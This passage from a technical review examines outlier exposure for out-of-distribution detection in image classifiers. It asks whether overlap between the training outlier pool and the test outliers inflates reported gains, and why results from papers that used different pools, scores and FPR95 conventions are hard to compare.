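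This objection shouldn't be given too much weight, because the CIFAR-100 result itself looks unreliable. Wang, Vaze and Han report that average AUROC over their six tests rose only from 78.7% to 79.6%. Lei and colleagues, who also trained with 300K Random Images, report a rise from 74.7% to 89.8%.

### Does a ban on shared categories solve the problem?

As its makers acknowledge, the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark used training outliers that shared categories with its test outliers. Zhang and colleagues write that this turned detection into "a trivial supervised classification problem". A classifier trained on labelled outliers of a given kind can reject more of that kind without being able to generalise to others.

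OpenOOD v1.5 requires that the outlier pool and the OOD test images share no categories. TIN-597 follows this rule, so shared categories cannot explain a good near-OOD score, except through objects that happen to appear in the background of a photograph.

The rule does not cover which collection the images come from. Tiny ImageNet makes up half of the near-OOD score for both CIFAR datasets, and its photographs come from ImageNet, as do the pool's. The far-OOD tests (MNIST digits, house numbers, textures and Places365) do not come from ImageNet. If the shared source were responsible for the gains, near-OOD detection should improve much more than far-OOD detection. The last column below gives the gain from exposure as a share of the gap between the plain classifier's AUROC and 100%.

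| ID data and test group | MSP alone | With exposure | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0 | 94.8 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7 | 96.0 | 57% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3 | 88.3 | 41% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8 | 81.4 | 16% |

Outlier exposure helped equally in both groups on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it helped much more where the test set shares a source with the pool. The far-OOD result on CIFAR-100 is also less certain than the near-OOD result, with a standard deviation over three training runs of 1.5 points rather than 0.1.

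Zhang and colleagues attribute the high near-OOD score on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. This is convincing, because even if the classifier reached an AUROC of 83.9% on CIFAR-10 images, the best that Meinke and colleagues achieved, it would need 92.7% on Tiny ImageNet to average 88.3% across the two. Zhang and colleagues add that outlier data does not seem to help with far-OOD images.

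The second point is too strong, because exposure improved on the plain classifier's far-OOD results for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a gain of 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. Several methods that use no outliers did better than exposure on these images. On CIFAR-100, for example, a training method called G-ODIN reached 85.7%. Li and colleagues found no improvement on MNIST with this pool, so the benefit probably varies a good deal among far-OOD images.

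A shared source does not guarantee a high score, either. Zhang and colleagues tested three other methods that use TIN-597. On the CIFAR-100 near-OOD tests, the plain classifier scored 80.3%. Two of the methods scored lower: MCD, which trains several classification layers to disagree about outliers, scored 77.1%, and UDG, which sorts a mixed pool into clusters, scored 78.0%. MixOE, which blends outliers with ID images, scored slightly higher, at 81.0%. Ordinary exposure may benefit much more because it uses every pool image, unaltered, as an outlier, which is the easiest way to learn what ImageNet pictures look like.

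On ImageNet-200, where the ID images also come from ImageNet, outlier exposure barely improved near-OOD detection. A shared source therefore seems to give the classifier a shortcut only when the pool and the test outliers have a feature in common that the ID images lack. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet have such a feature when CIFAR is the ID set, but 300K Random Images and CIFAR-100 do not.

The time-series benchmark uses a stricter rule. It divides its outlier datasets into two groups and always takes the pool from the group it is not testing on. The stated reason is that a model could otherwise memorise signatures of particular datasets, which would inflate AUROC and make results impossible to compare across studies. The same rule for CIFAR would exclude testing on Tiny ImageNet after training on TIN-597. Another benchmark, SCOOD, mixes ID images into an unlabelled pool. According to *Predictive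 Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, this forces a model to separate ID images from outliers by meaning, because being in the pool no longer marks an image as an outlier.

### SSB-hard and a pool from ImageNet-21K

Overlap is a greater risk for ImageNet-1K classifiers. SSB-hard's categories come from ImageNet-21K, and Wang, Vaze and Han trace them to the cleaned version, ImageNet-21K-P. A pool made by removing only the ImageNet-1K classes from that collection would still contain all 980 test categories, and could include the test images themselves. A near-OOD score on SSB-hard would then measure ordinary supervised learning, a fault that Zhang and colleagues found in their own first version.

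Deleting the 980 categories from the pool would remove most of the problem, though related categories would remain. The pool would still share a source with SSB-hard, but so do the ID images, and the ImageNet-200 result suggests that sharing a source does little to inflate scores. The deletion would also make the pool less varied, which could also lower the score, so the test would need a control, such as deleting 980 other classes at random.

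No experiment discussed here makes that comparison. The closest is in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which used ImageNet-21K-P as the pool in its main experiment and 800 ImageNet-1K classes in another. The smaller pool contains none of the SSB-hard categories, which are all outside ImageNet-1K. Ordinary exposure had a worse FPR95 with the smaller pool than with the larger one (69.2% against 61.9%) but a better AUROC (85.8% against 81.6%). The ID data also changed, from 1,000 classes to 100, so it is unclear how much overlap contributed.

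### Gains on outliers unlike the pool

The best-known reply to the overlap argument is that the house-number classifier from 2018 became better at rejecting icons, letters and noise after exposure to natural photographs. The appendix by Hendrycks and colleagues contains further relevant cases, some less favourable. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with outliers as the positives.

| Classifier and pool | Test outliers | MSP alone | With exposure |
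|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, exposed to Tiny Images | Icons and emojis | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| House numbers, exposed to Tiny Images | Photographed letters | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| House numbers, exposed to Tiny Images | Gaussian noise | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, exposed to ImageNet-22K | House numbers | 52.3 | 0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, exposed to ImageNet-22K | Places365 scenes | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, exposed to ImageNet-22K | Other ImageNet classes | 67.3 | 11.6 |
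| Tiny ImageNet, exposed to ImageNet-22K | Rademacher noise | 51.7 | 49.0 |
| Places365, exposed to ImageNet-22K | Icons and emojis | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| Places365, exposed to ImageNet-22K | ImageNet-1K | 86.3 | 65.3 |
| Places365, exposed to ImageNet-22K | New kinds of scene | 87.3 | 87.5 |

The icons are weaker evidence than Gaussian noise, because the drawings in Tiny Images must include some icons and pictures of lettering. A search engine would hardly ever return Gaussian noise.

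House numbers are also an unusually easy case. The plain classifier already had an average false-alarm rate of only 6.3%, and pictures of digits are so uniform that almost any varied pool would teach the network to recognize images that aren't digits. The result shows that a classifier can get better at detecting outliers unlike anything in its pool, but it is little evidence of how well the method works on outliers that closely resemble the known classes.

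The Tiny ImageNet classifier is a better test of the overlap argument. Among the test sets of real pictures, the other ImageNet classes have the most in common with the pool and come from the same source. Yet after outlier exposure, the error was higher on them (11.6%) than on textures (4.8%), house numbers or scenes. These images are also the closest to the known classes, which evidently mattered more than their similarity to the pool.

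Noise is not always easy to detect, though. After exposure, the Tiny ImageNet classifier had hardly improved at detecting Rademacher noise, and its FPR95 on Gaussian noise was still 45.4%. Part of the problem is the score, because MSP uses only the top class and missed some of what the network had learned about noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced MSP with the cross-entropy between the prediction and the uniform distribution, which takes every class into account, AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

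The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that overlap explains the gains. The hardest test for the Places365 classifier consists of 69 kinds of scene outside its classes. Exposure to ImageNet-22K, which contains mainly objects, removed all the errors on icons but did not improve results on this test, because learning that objects are not scenes does not teach a network which scenes are new.

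### How far the evidence reaches

Outlier exposure can improve detection of far-OOD images without overlap between the pool and the test images. It helped with images of noise and house numbers even when the training pool contained few or none of them, and it helped a CIFAR-10 classifier as much on far-OOD tests as on tests that include the pool's own source. Wang, Vaze and Han therefore overstate the role of overlap when they write that a boost is possible "only when" the pool overlaps sufficiently with the test outliers. Closer overlap may still add a few points, as it seems to do for YFCC-15M on Places365.

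The argument that overlap explains the gains is stronger for near-OOD images. Large gains on these images have come mostly from pools that share a source with the test outliers, while other pools have often failed to improve detection or made it worse.

The gains seem to depend less on whether the pool and test images share categories than on whether they share a source. In Meinke and colleagues' comparison, Open Images raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 by only about one point, although it must contain most of CIFAR-100's everyday objects, such as bottles and chairs. 300K Random Images, with those categories supposedly filtered out, added more than five points on CIFAR+10. This conclusion is an inference, because the two experiments used different known classes and nobody has verified the filter.

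If the pool and the test outliers share a source, the fairness of the result depends on whether the ID images share it too. In many real uses, the same camera captures familiar and unfamiliar objects, so it is realistic to test with all images in one format and sensible to choose a pool in that format. A test is much less realistic when only the pool and the outliers share a format, because the network can then score well by recognising the format.

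Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. One would process a single pool in two ways, once to match the ID images and once to match the test outliers. The other would remove the test categories from a pool and compare the result with that of removing the same number of other categories.

### Known objects in the pool

Unlike the other kinds of overlap, known objects in the pool make exposure look worse than it could be. Lei and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images into a CIFAR-100 pool and tested ordinary exposure, their own method MVOL, and WOODS, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed for mixed pools. The table gives AUROC in percent for their CIFAR-10 classifier, which scored 89.8% without a pool.

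| Share of the pool from known classes | Outlier exposure | MVOL | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| 5% | 95.6 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| 10% | 95.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| 30% | 92.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 90.2 | 95.2 | 95.9 |

Ordinary exposure loses nearly all of its benefit when half of the pool is contaminated, and contamination can even make it harmful. In a second series of experiments, Lei and colleagues used ensemble distillation, training each network to copy the combined predictions of several others. Without a pool, the classifier had an FPR95 of 40.6%, with ID images as the positives. Exposure reduced this to 23.1% when 5% of the pool showed known classes, but increased it to 51.2% when 30% did.

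MVOL is more robust because its training target for a pool image is the network's current probability for each class, capped at a fixed limit, instead of 1/K for every class. Capping a probability makes the targets add up to less than one, which weakens the correction when the network is very confident.

The downward push on a class's score is its current probability times the sum of all targets, minus its own target. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the network assigns a cat probability of 0.95 to a cat image in the pool. The target for "cat" is 0.2 and the targets for the other classes still total 0.05, so all targets sum to 0.25. The push against "cat" is then 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.2, or about 0.04. With ordinary exposure and ten classes, each target is 0.1, and the push would be 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

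For a real outlier with a cat probability of 0.5 and the rest spread evenly, MVOL's push is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.15. So MVOL corrects an uncertain prediction more strongly than a confident one, whereas ordinary exposure does the opposite. MVOL may therefore correct too weakly when the network confidently mistakes a true outlier for a known class, an error that exposure should fix. That may be why its AUROC is slightly lower than ordinary exposure's when the pool is clean.

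These experiments probably overstate the harm from known objects in pools from other sources. The contaminating images came from CIFAR-10 itself, so the network could not use differences in image processing to tell a cat in the pool from a cat in the ID data.

Generated outliers have a similar problem. In the street-scene paper, the image generator sometimes altered known objects while adding an outlier to a picture. The researchers had to restore those regions so that the detector would not learn to reject modified versions of the objects it was meant to find.

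### Known objects in the test set

The outlier images in a test set can also contain objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. If an "outlier" photograph for an ImageNet-1K classifier shows a banana beside an unfamiliar fruit, a confident prediction of "banana" is correct but counts as a missed outlier.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined this problem in the usual ImageNet test sets and introduced a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO's makers inspected every image by hand to confirm that it shows no ImageNet-1K object. *In or Out?* found that many detectors work better than earlier results had suggested, once contaminated images no longer count as missed outliers.

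Known objects in an outlier test set can greatly inflate a detector's measured error. The NINCO team rejected 165 of the 400 images it took from the set called IN1k-OOD. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of images with known objects would accept about 157 of those 165 if it treated them like any other such images. Its apparent FPR95 would then be 39%, even though it had accepted no real outlier. For the plant photographs, where the team rejected 17 of 400, the same detector would appear to have an FPR95 of about 4%. A comparison of two methods on IN1k-OOD could easily favour the one that is worse at recognising known objects.

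Cleaning does not make every detector look good. *In or Out?* also reports that many combinations of detector and classifier fail simple checks, called OOD unit tests. Some of the remaining images are still difficult. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best detector for EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, had an FPR95 of 12.2% on cleaned images from older test sets and 16.9% on NINCO.

Contamination can also distort a comparison between pools. If a pool of web photographs contains many street scenes with traffic lights, which are an ImageNet-1K class, exposure lowers the classifier's confidence on such scenes. When the test outliers include similar scenes, the measured detection performance improves, although the classifier has become worse at recognising a class it should know. A carefully filtered pool would not get this improvement and could look inferior. Ordinary classification accuracy might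 not reveal the problem, because most ImageNet-1K test photographs show their object prominently rather than in the background of a busy street.

For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the known classes. Many older comparisons of pools used these test sets without removing such images.

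## Can results from papers that used different pools be compared?

Results from papers that used different pools mostly can't be compared, at least not using the averages that the papers print. Papers that propose a new variant of outlier exposure usually run the original method as a baseline. If results were comparable, that baseline would score about the same in each paper, apart from the effect of the pool. But its mean FPR95 on CIFAR-100 ranges from 10.0% to 82.1%, and even papers that used the same pool can differ by about 35 points.

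### The same baseline in different papers

Half of the ten papers in the first table date from 2025 or 2026. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) combines copies of a network's weights saved at different points in training, and tests the result with and without outlier exposure. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uniform target for pool images with a softened version of the network's own prediction. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a method similar to outlier exposure that fine-tunes a classifier to be less confident on pool images.

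| Paper | Pool | Filter | Pool images | Network and training | Test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) | 80 Million Tiny Images | Exact CIFAR images | About 800,000 seen | Wide ResNet-40-2, fine-tuned for 10 epochs | 8 sets, 3 of them artificial |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022) | Open Images | None described | About 10 million draws | 100 epochs with AutoAugment | 7 sets for CIFAR-10, 6 for CIFAR-100 |
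| Jiang and colleagues (DOS, 2023) | 300K Random Images; ImageNet-RC | CIFAR and scene classes; none | 300,000; 1.28 million available | DenseNet-101, 100 epochs | 6 sets |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | TIN-597 | Tiny ImageNet classes; classes related to CIFAR | About 765,000 available | ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 2 near-OOD and 4 far-OOD sets |
| Lei and colleagues (2024) | 300K Random Images | CIFAR and scene classes | 300,000 available | Wide ResNet-40-2 | 6 sets |
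| Li and colleagues (2025) | TIN-597 | As above | About 765,000 available | ResNet-18 | Several sets, including MNIST |
| *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) | Tiny ImageNet | None described | 6,000 | Wide ResNet-40-2, fine-tuned for 10 epochs | 4,000 other Tiny ImageNet images |
| Wan and colleagues (2026) | TIN-597 | As above | About 765,000 available | Several networks | Near-OOD and far-OOD groups |
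| Shinohara and Aizawa (2026) | 300K Random Images | CIFAR and scene classes | 300,000 available | ResNet-50, 200 epochs and then 50 more | 3 sets |
| *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) | Tiny ImageNet | None described | Up to 100,000 available | Wide ResNet-40-2, fine-tuned for 10 epochs | 5 sets |

The second table gives the mean FPR95 (in percent) of ordinary outlier exposure for six of these papers. The mean for Shinohara and Aizawa is calculated from their three test sets. A dash marks a combination left out of the comparison.

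| Paper | Pool | Positives | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 80 Million Tiny Images | Outliers | 9.5 | 38.5 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Open Images | ID images | 15.2 | 35.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues (DOS) | ImageNet-RC | ID images | – | 10.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues (DOS) | 300K Random Images | ID images | – | 47.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 300K Random Images | ID images | 4.3 | 46.5 |
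| *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Tiny ImageNet | ID images | 13.8 | – |
| Shinohara and Aizawa | 300K Random Images | Not stated | – | 82.1 |

### What the pool can explain

The two DOS rows differ only in the pool, so theirs is the one gap in the table that the pool must have caused.

The pool is a plausible cause of the difference between 4.3% and 13.8% on CIFAR-10. Both papers used a Wide ResNet-40-2 and counted ID images as positives, and their plain classifiers had similar FPR95s of 56.3% and 52.2%. But one average covers six test sets and the other five, and nobody has run both pools on the same tests with the same training schedule. The 2026 paper *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also takes its 13.8%, with attribution, from the 2023 paper that introduced DivOE. Copying a baseline saves computing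 time and is reasonable if the protocol is the same, but two papers with the same baseline figure may be reporting a single measurement.

The largest discrepancy is between papers that used the same pool, so the pool cannot explain it. On CIFAR-100 with 300K Random Images, Lei and colleagues and the DOS paper report FPR95 within a point of each other, while Shinohara and Aizawa report a figure 35 points higher. Before outlier exposure, Shinohara and Aizawa's classifier performed about as well as Lei and colleagues', with a mean AUROC of 74.2% compared with 74.7%. Outlier exposure then cut FPR95 by 34 points for Lei and colleagues and by 3.4 for Shinohara and Aizawa.

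The choice of tests doesn't explain the difference either. With exposure, the FPR95 on house numbers was 80.2% in Shinohara and Aizawa's experiment and 42.6% in the DOS paper, and on textures it was 84.0% and 57.0%. That leaves the network and the training as possible explanations. Shinohara and Aizawa give the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but not the weight of the outlier loss or the number of pool images in each batch. A low value of either could make exposure too weak to matter. They also list an accuracy of 73.94% for the fine-tuned network both with and without exposure, which may be a coincidence or a copied entry.

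Such sensitivity to training isn't unusual. For two side experiments in 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-40-4 classifiers on CIFAR-10 without an outlier pool, using code from two other research groups. Averaged over the test sets, the FPR95 of MSP was 32.3% with one group's code and 49.3% with the other's. With outlier exposure, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 in the same paper ranged from 6.2% to 14.0%, depending on the network and on whether training started from scratch. A difference of a few points between two papers is therefore very weak evidence about their pools.

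### Two meanings of FPR95

Even with the same pool and network, FPR95 depends on which images count as positives. Hendrycks and colleagues counted outliers as positives, while many later papers count ID images.

Suppose that a classifier gives these confidences to 20 ID images and 20 outliers:

| Confidence | ID images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 11 | 0 |
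| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 18 |

If outliers are the positives, the detector must reject 19 of the 20 outliers, so it rejects every image with a confidence of 0.94 or less. This also rejects 12 ID images, which gives an FPR95 of 60%. If ID images are the positives, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 ID images, so it accepts every image with a confidence of 0.90 or more. This also accepts two outliers, which gives an FPR95 of 10%.

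Both figures are correct. The first depends heavily on the few outliers that look most like ID images, and the second on the ID images the classifier is least sure about. AUROC is 94% under both conventions because swapping the labels doesn't change it as long as the score is also reversed.

Published results show the same effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the exposed networks that Hendrycks and colleagues had released, but counted ID images as positives. For the CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the 2018 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gives an FPR95 of 62.1%, and Bitterwolf and colleagues give 79.8%. With house numbers as outliers, it falls from 42.9% to 34.4%. The convention may not account for all of the difference, because the 2018 figures are averages over ten runs and Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a single released network. It probably accounts for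 most of the difference on CIFAR-10 images, since the plain classifiers show nearly the same rise, from 64.9% to over 81%. No fixed correction can convert one kind of FPR95 into the other, so a conversion requires the individual scores.

Readers can't always tell which convention a paper follows. Shinohara and Aizawa don't state it. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positives in their benchmark. Wan and colleagues use that benchmark's datasets but describe a threshold that accepts about 95% of ID images, as in the other convention.

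AUPR also depends on the share of outliers in the test. In the example, catching 19 outliers gives a precision of 61%, which would fall to 24% at the 2018 paper's ratio of one outlier to five inliers. The same detector would therefore get a higher AUPR on a balanced test than on the 2018 paper's test.

The choice of score also affects the results. In the 2018 paper, using the cross-entropy score instead of MSP lowered the FPR95 of the exposed CIFAR-100 networks from 38.5% to 33.3%, with no further training. A later paper could report such a gain as progress in outlier exposure when only the score had changed.

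### Methods with a pool beside methods without one

Many papers put methods that train on outliers in the same table as methods that don't. Lei and colleagues do this more carefully than most in their main table. They group the methods by the kind of outliers used, use the same pool for every method that needs one, and average five runs. The selection below shows FPR95 in percent, with ID images as positives. The last column is for networks trained by ensemble distillation.

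| Method | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 56.3 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| KNN (distance to the nearest training images) | None | 30.9 | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| Mahalanobis (distance to the class averages) | None | 24.0 | 46.4 | 42.4 |
| ATOL | Artificial | 12.9 | 64.7 | 74.1 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 300K Random Images | 4.7 | 52.4 | 52.8 |
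| Outlier exposure | 300K Random Images | 4.3 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| MVOL | 300K Random Images | 3.3 | 43.0 | 36.6 |

The pool is clearly worth using on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the Mahalanobis score ties with outlier exposure without training on any outliers, and it does better on the distilled networks. Exposure has a slightly higher AUROC on the ordinary networks (89.8% against 87.4%). Someone who compared exposure only with MSP would conclude that the pool removes over 40% of the errors on CIFAR-100, but a better score on the plain network removes just as many.

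That tie doesn't hold on other tests. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-100 has an AUROC of 58.7% on near-OOD images and 69.4% on far-OOD images, compared with 80.3% and 77.8% for MSP. In Shinohara and Aizawa's experiments, it gets 86.6% on textures but 51.5% on Places365, which is close to chance. Its advantage over MSP depends on the test images, so the choice of tests could make the pool look essential or useless.

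The results for individual test sets in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* show how easily this happens. The paper compares ordinary exposure, using Tiny ImageNet as the pool, with Mahalanobis++, a later version of the Mahalanobis score. The table gives FPR95 in percent for CIFAR-10.

| Test outliers | Outlier exposure | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 21.8 | 15.7 |
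| Places365 | 44.9 | 45.3 |
| iSUN | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| LSUN, cropped | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the five | 13.5 | 19.6 |
| Mean without iSUN and resized LSUN | 22.6 | 20.9 |

Averaged over all five test sets, outlier exposure wins by six points, but it loses by almost two without iSUN and the resized LSUN images. RecOE, the paper's own method, leads in both cases, with 4.4% on all five sets and 6.8% on the remaining three. In the DOS paper, iSUN and the resized LSUN images also gave a suspicious 0.0% with ImageNet-RC, probably because of traces of resizing.

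Methods listed as using "no pool" can also differ in whether they used test images. According to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier works, including the original Mahalanobis paper, used test images to choose their settings. This gave their methods information about the test outliers, which outlier exposure is supposed to do without. Outlier exposure has a hidden advantage of its own when it includes extra training on the ID images, as in the ImageNet-1K results for RecOE.

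A fairer design applies each score to the network before and after exposure, so that the effect of the score can be separated from the effect of exposure. In Shinohara and Aizawa's three tests, exposure lowered the mean FPR95 of MSP from 85.5% to 82.1% and that of the Mahalanobis score from 72.4% to 70.8%. Switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score without exposure lowered it by 13 points, about four times as much as exposure did with MSP. Exposure was unusually weak in these experiments, so the ratio isn't typical, but reporting results this way would let readers of any paper see where its improvement came from.

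### One fixed pool for each benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 because they found the field's evaluations too inconsistent to track progress. They charted the test sets used in more than 100 papers from the main conferences and found no common pattern in the combinations. OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the pool and the test images for each benchmark, provides public code, and uses three training runs for each method.

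Two methods that follow the protocol use the same outliers, so a reader can attribute a difference between their results to the methods or their training. For example, Wan and colleagues report that AOE lowers the FPR95 of outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 by 0.6 points for near-OOD images and 9.1 points for far-OOD images, and a difference in pools can't explain these reductions.

It doesn't show whether the gain would hold with another pool. AOE divides the network's logits for a pool image by a learned temperature before the softmax and trains on the resulting flatter prediction. For a school bus in the pool, the network can then still give "truck" a slightly higher probability than "cat", whereas ordinary outlier exposure trains it to give both the same probability. The benefit should therefore depend on how many pool images resemble the known classes. TIN-597 leaves out the classes related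 to CIFAR, so AOE might do better with a pool that still had them, or worse if some of those images were actually trucks.

Methods can rank differently in papers that used different pools. On CIFAR-10, MixOE is far behind ordinary exposure in OpenOOD v1.5, with an AUROC of 88.7% against 94.8% on near-OOD images and 91.9% against 96.0% on far-OOD images. In the comparison that used Tiny ImageNet as the pool, the two methods tie at 97.5%. The networks, schedules and tests also differ, so the pool may not be the cause of the change.

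One reason may be tuning. Zhang and colleagues used each method's official code and settings where they could, which is fair to the designers, but most of these settings come from work with other pools. Designers of new methods have an advantage because they can tune them on TIN-597. Testing with a single clean pool is also a poor way to judge methods built for contaminated ones. UDG, which was designed for pools that contain some ID images, scores 89.9% on the CIFAR-10 near-OOD tests, five points below ordinary exposure. The order can reverse with a contaminated pool, as it did for ordinary exposure and WOODS in the experiments of Lei and colleagues.

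The validation images add to the problem. For both CIFAR sets, the benchmark sets aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes and uses them to choose settings and the best checkpoint. None of these classes appear among the test outliers, but some test outliers also come from ImageNet, as does the pool. A checkpoint that has learned to recognise shrunken ImageNet photographs will therefore look good in training, validation and testing.

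Nobody seems to have counted how many papers follow the fixed-pool rule. Of the five papers from 2025 and 2026 in the first table, only two, by Li and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues, use TIN-597. Five papers are far too few for an estimate, but they show that the older practices continue. Two of the other three train on Tiny ImageNet, which OpenOOD v1.5 reserves for testing, so their networks could not be included in its near-OOD comparison without breaking its rules.

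*Foundations of Reliable Inference* takes both its training and test outliers from Tiny ImageNet. Of 10,000 images from 200 classes, it trains on a random 6,000 and tests on the other 4,000. The two sets share no images, but practically every test class must also be in the training pool, with about 30 examples each. The result therefore isn't comparable with one on kinds of outlier that the classifier wasn't trained on, even if the two papers' metrics have the same name.

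### What a paper has to report

A description of the pool should give its version, the classes or images removed, and the method for resizing the rest. A name such as "Tiny ImageNet" or "300K Random Images" identifies a download, but not whether the authors filtered it again or used only part of it. The description should also give both the number of different images in the pool and the total number of draws, because training may reuse images. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* uses 6,000 outliers over 2,820 training steps, so if each step used only 32 of them, the network would see each one about 15 times.

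Readers need to know the weight of the outlier loss, the number of pool images in each batch, the starting point of training and the number of epochs. Without the first two, nobody can work out why exposure helped Shinohara and Aizawa's network so little. Papers should also report results for a plain classifier given the same extra training without the pool, and the accuracy of both classifiers on the ID images.

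A paper should report results for each test set separately, so that readers can drop a doubtful one or average only the sets that two papers share. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2018, which is why others can still use their figures. A paper also has to state the score, which class counts as positive, the ratio of outliers to ID images if it reports AUPR, the number of runs and their spread. The spread can be large. In Lei and colleagues' five runs, the FPR95 of ordinary exposure on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, more than MVOL's average improvement over ordinary exposure.

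Authors should say which outliers they used to choose their settings, and mark the baselines they copied. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* does both. The most useful addition would be a second pool, with both ordinary exposure and the new method trained on each pool. This would double the computing time for those runs, which is modest for CIFAR. In the Subspace Learning paper, fine-tuning a Wide ResNet-40-2 by ordinary exposure took about 14 seconds per epoch on one graphics card. Publishing the raw scores for every test image would take almost no extra effort, and would let anyone recalculate FPR95 under either convention.
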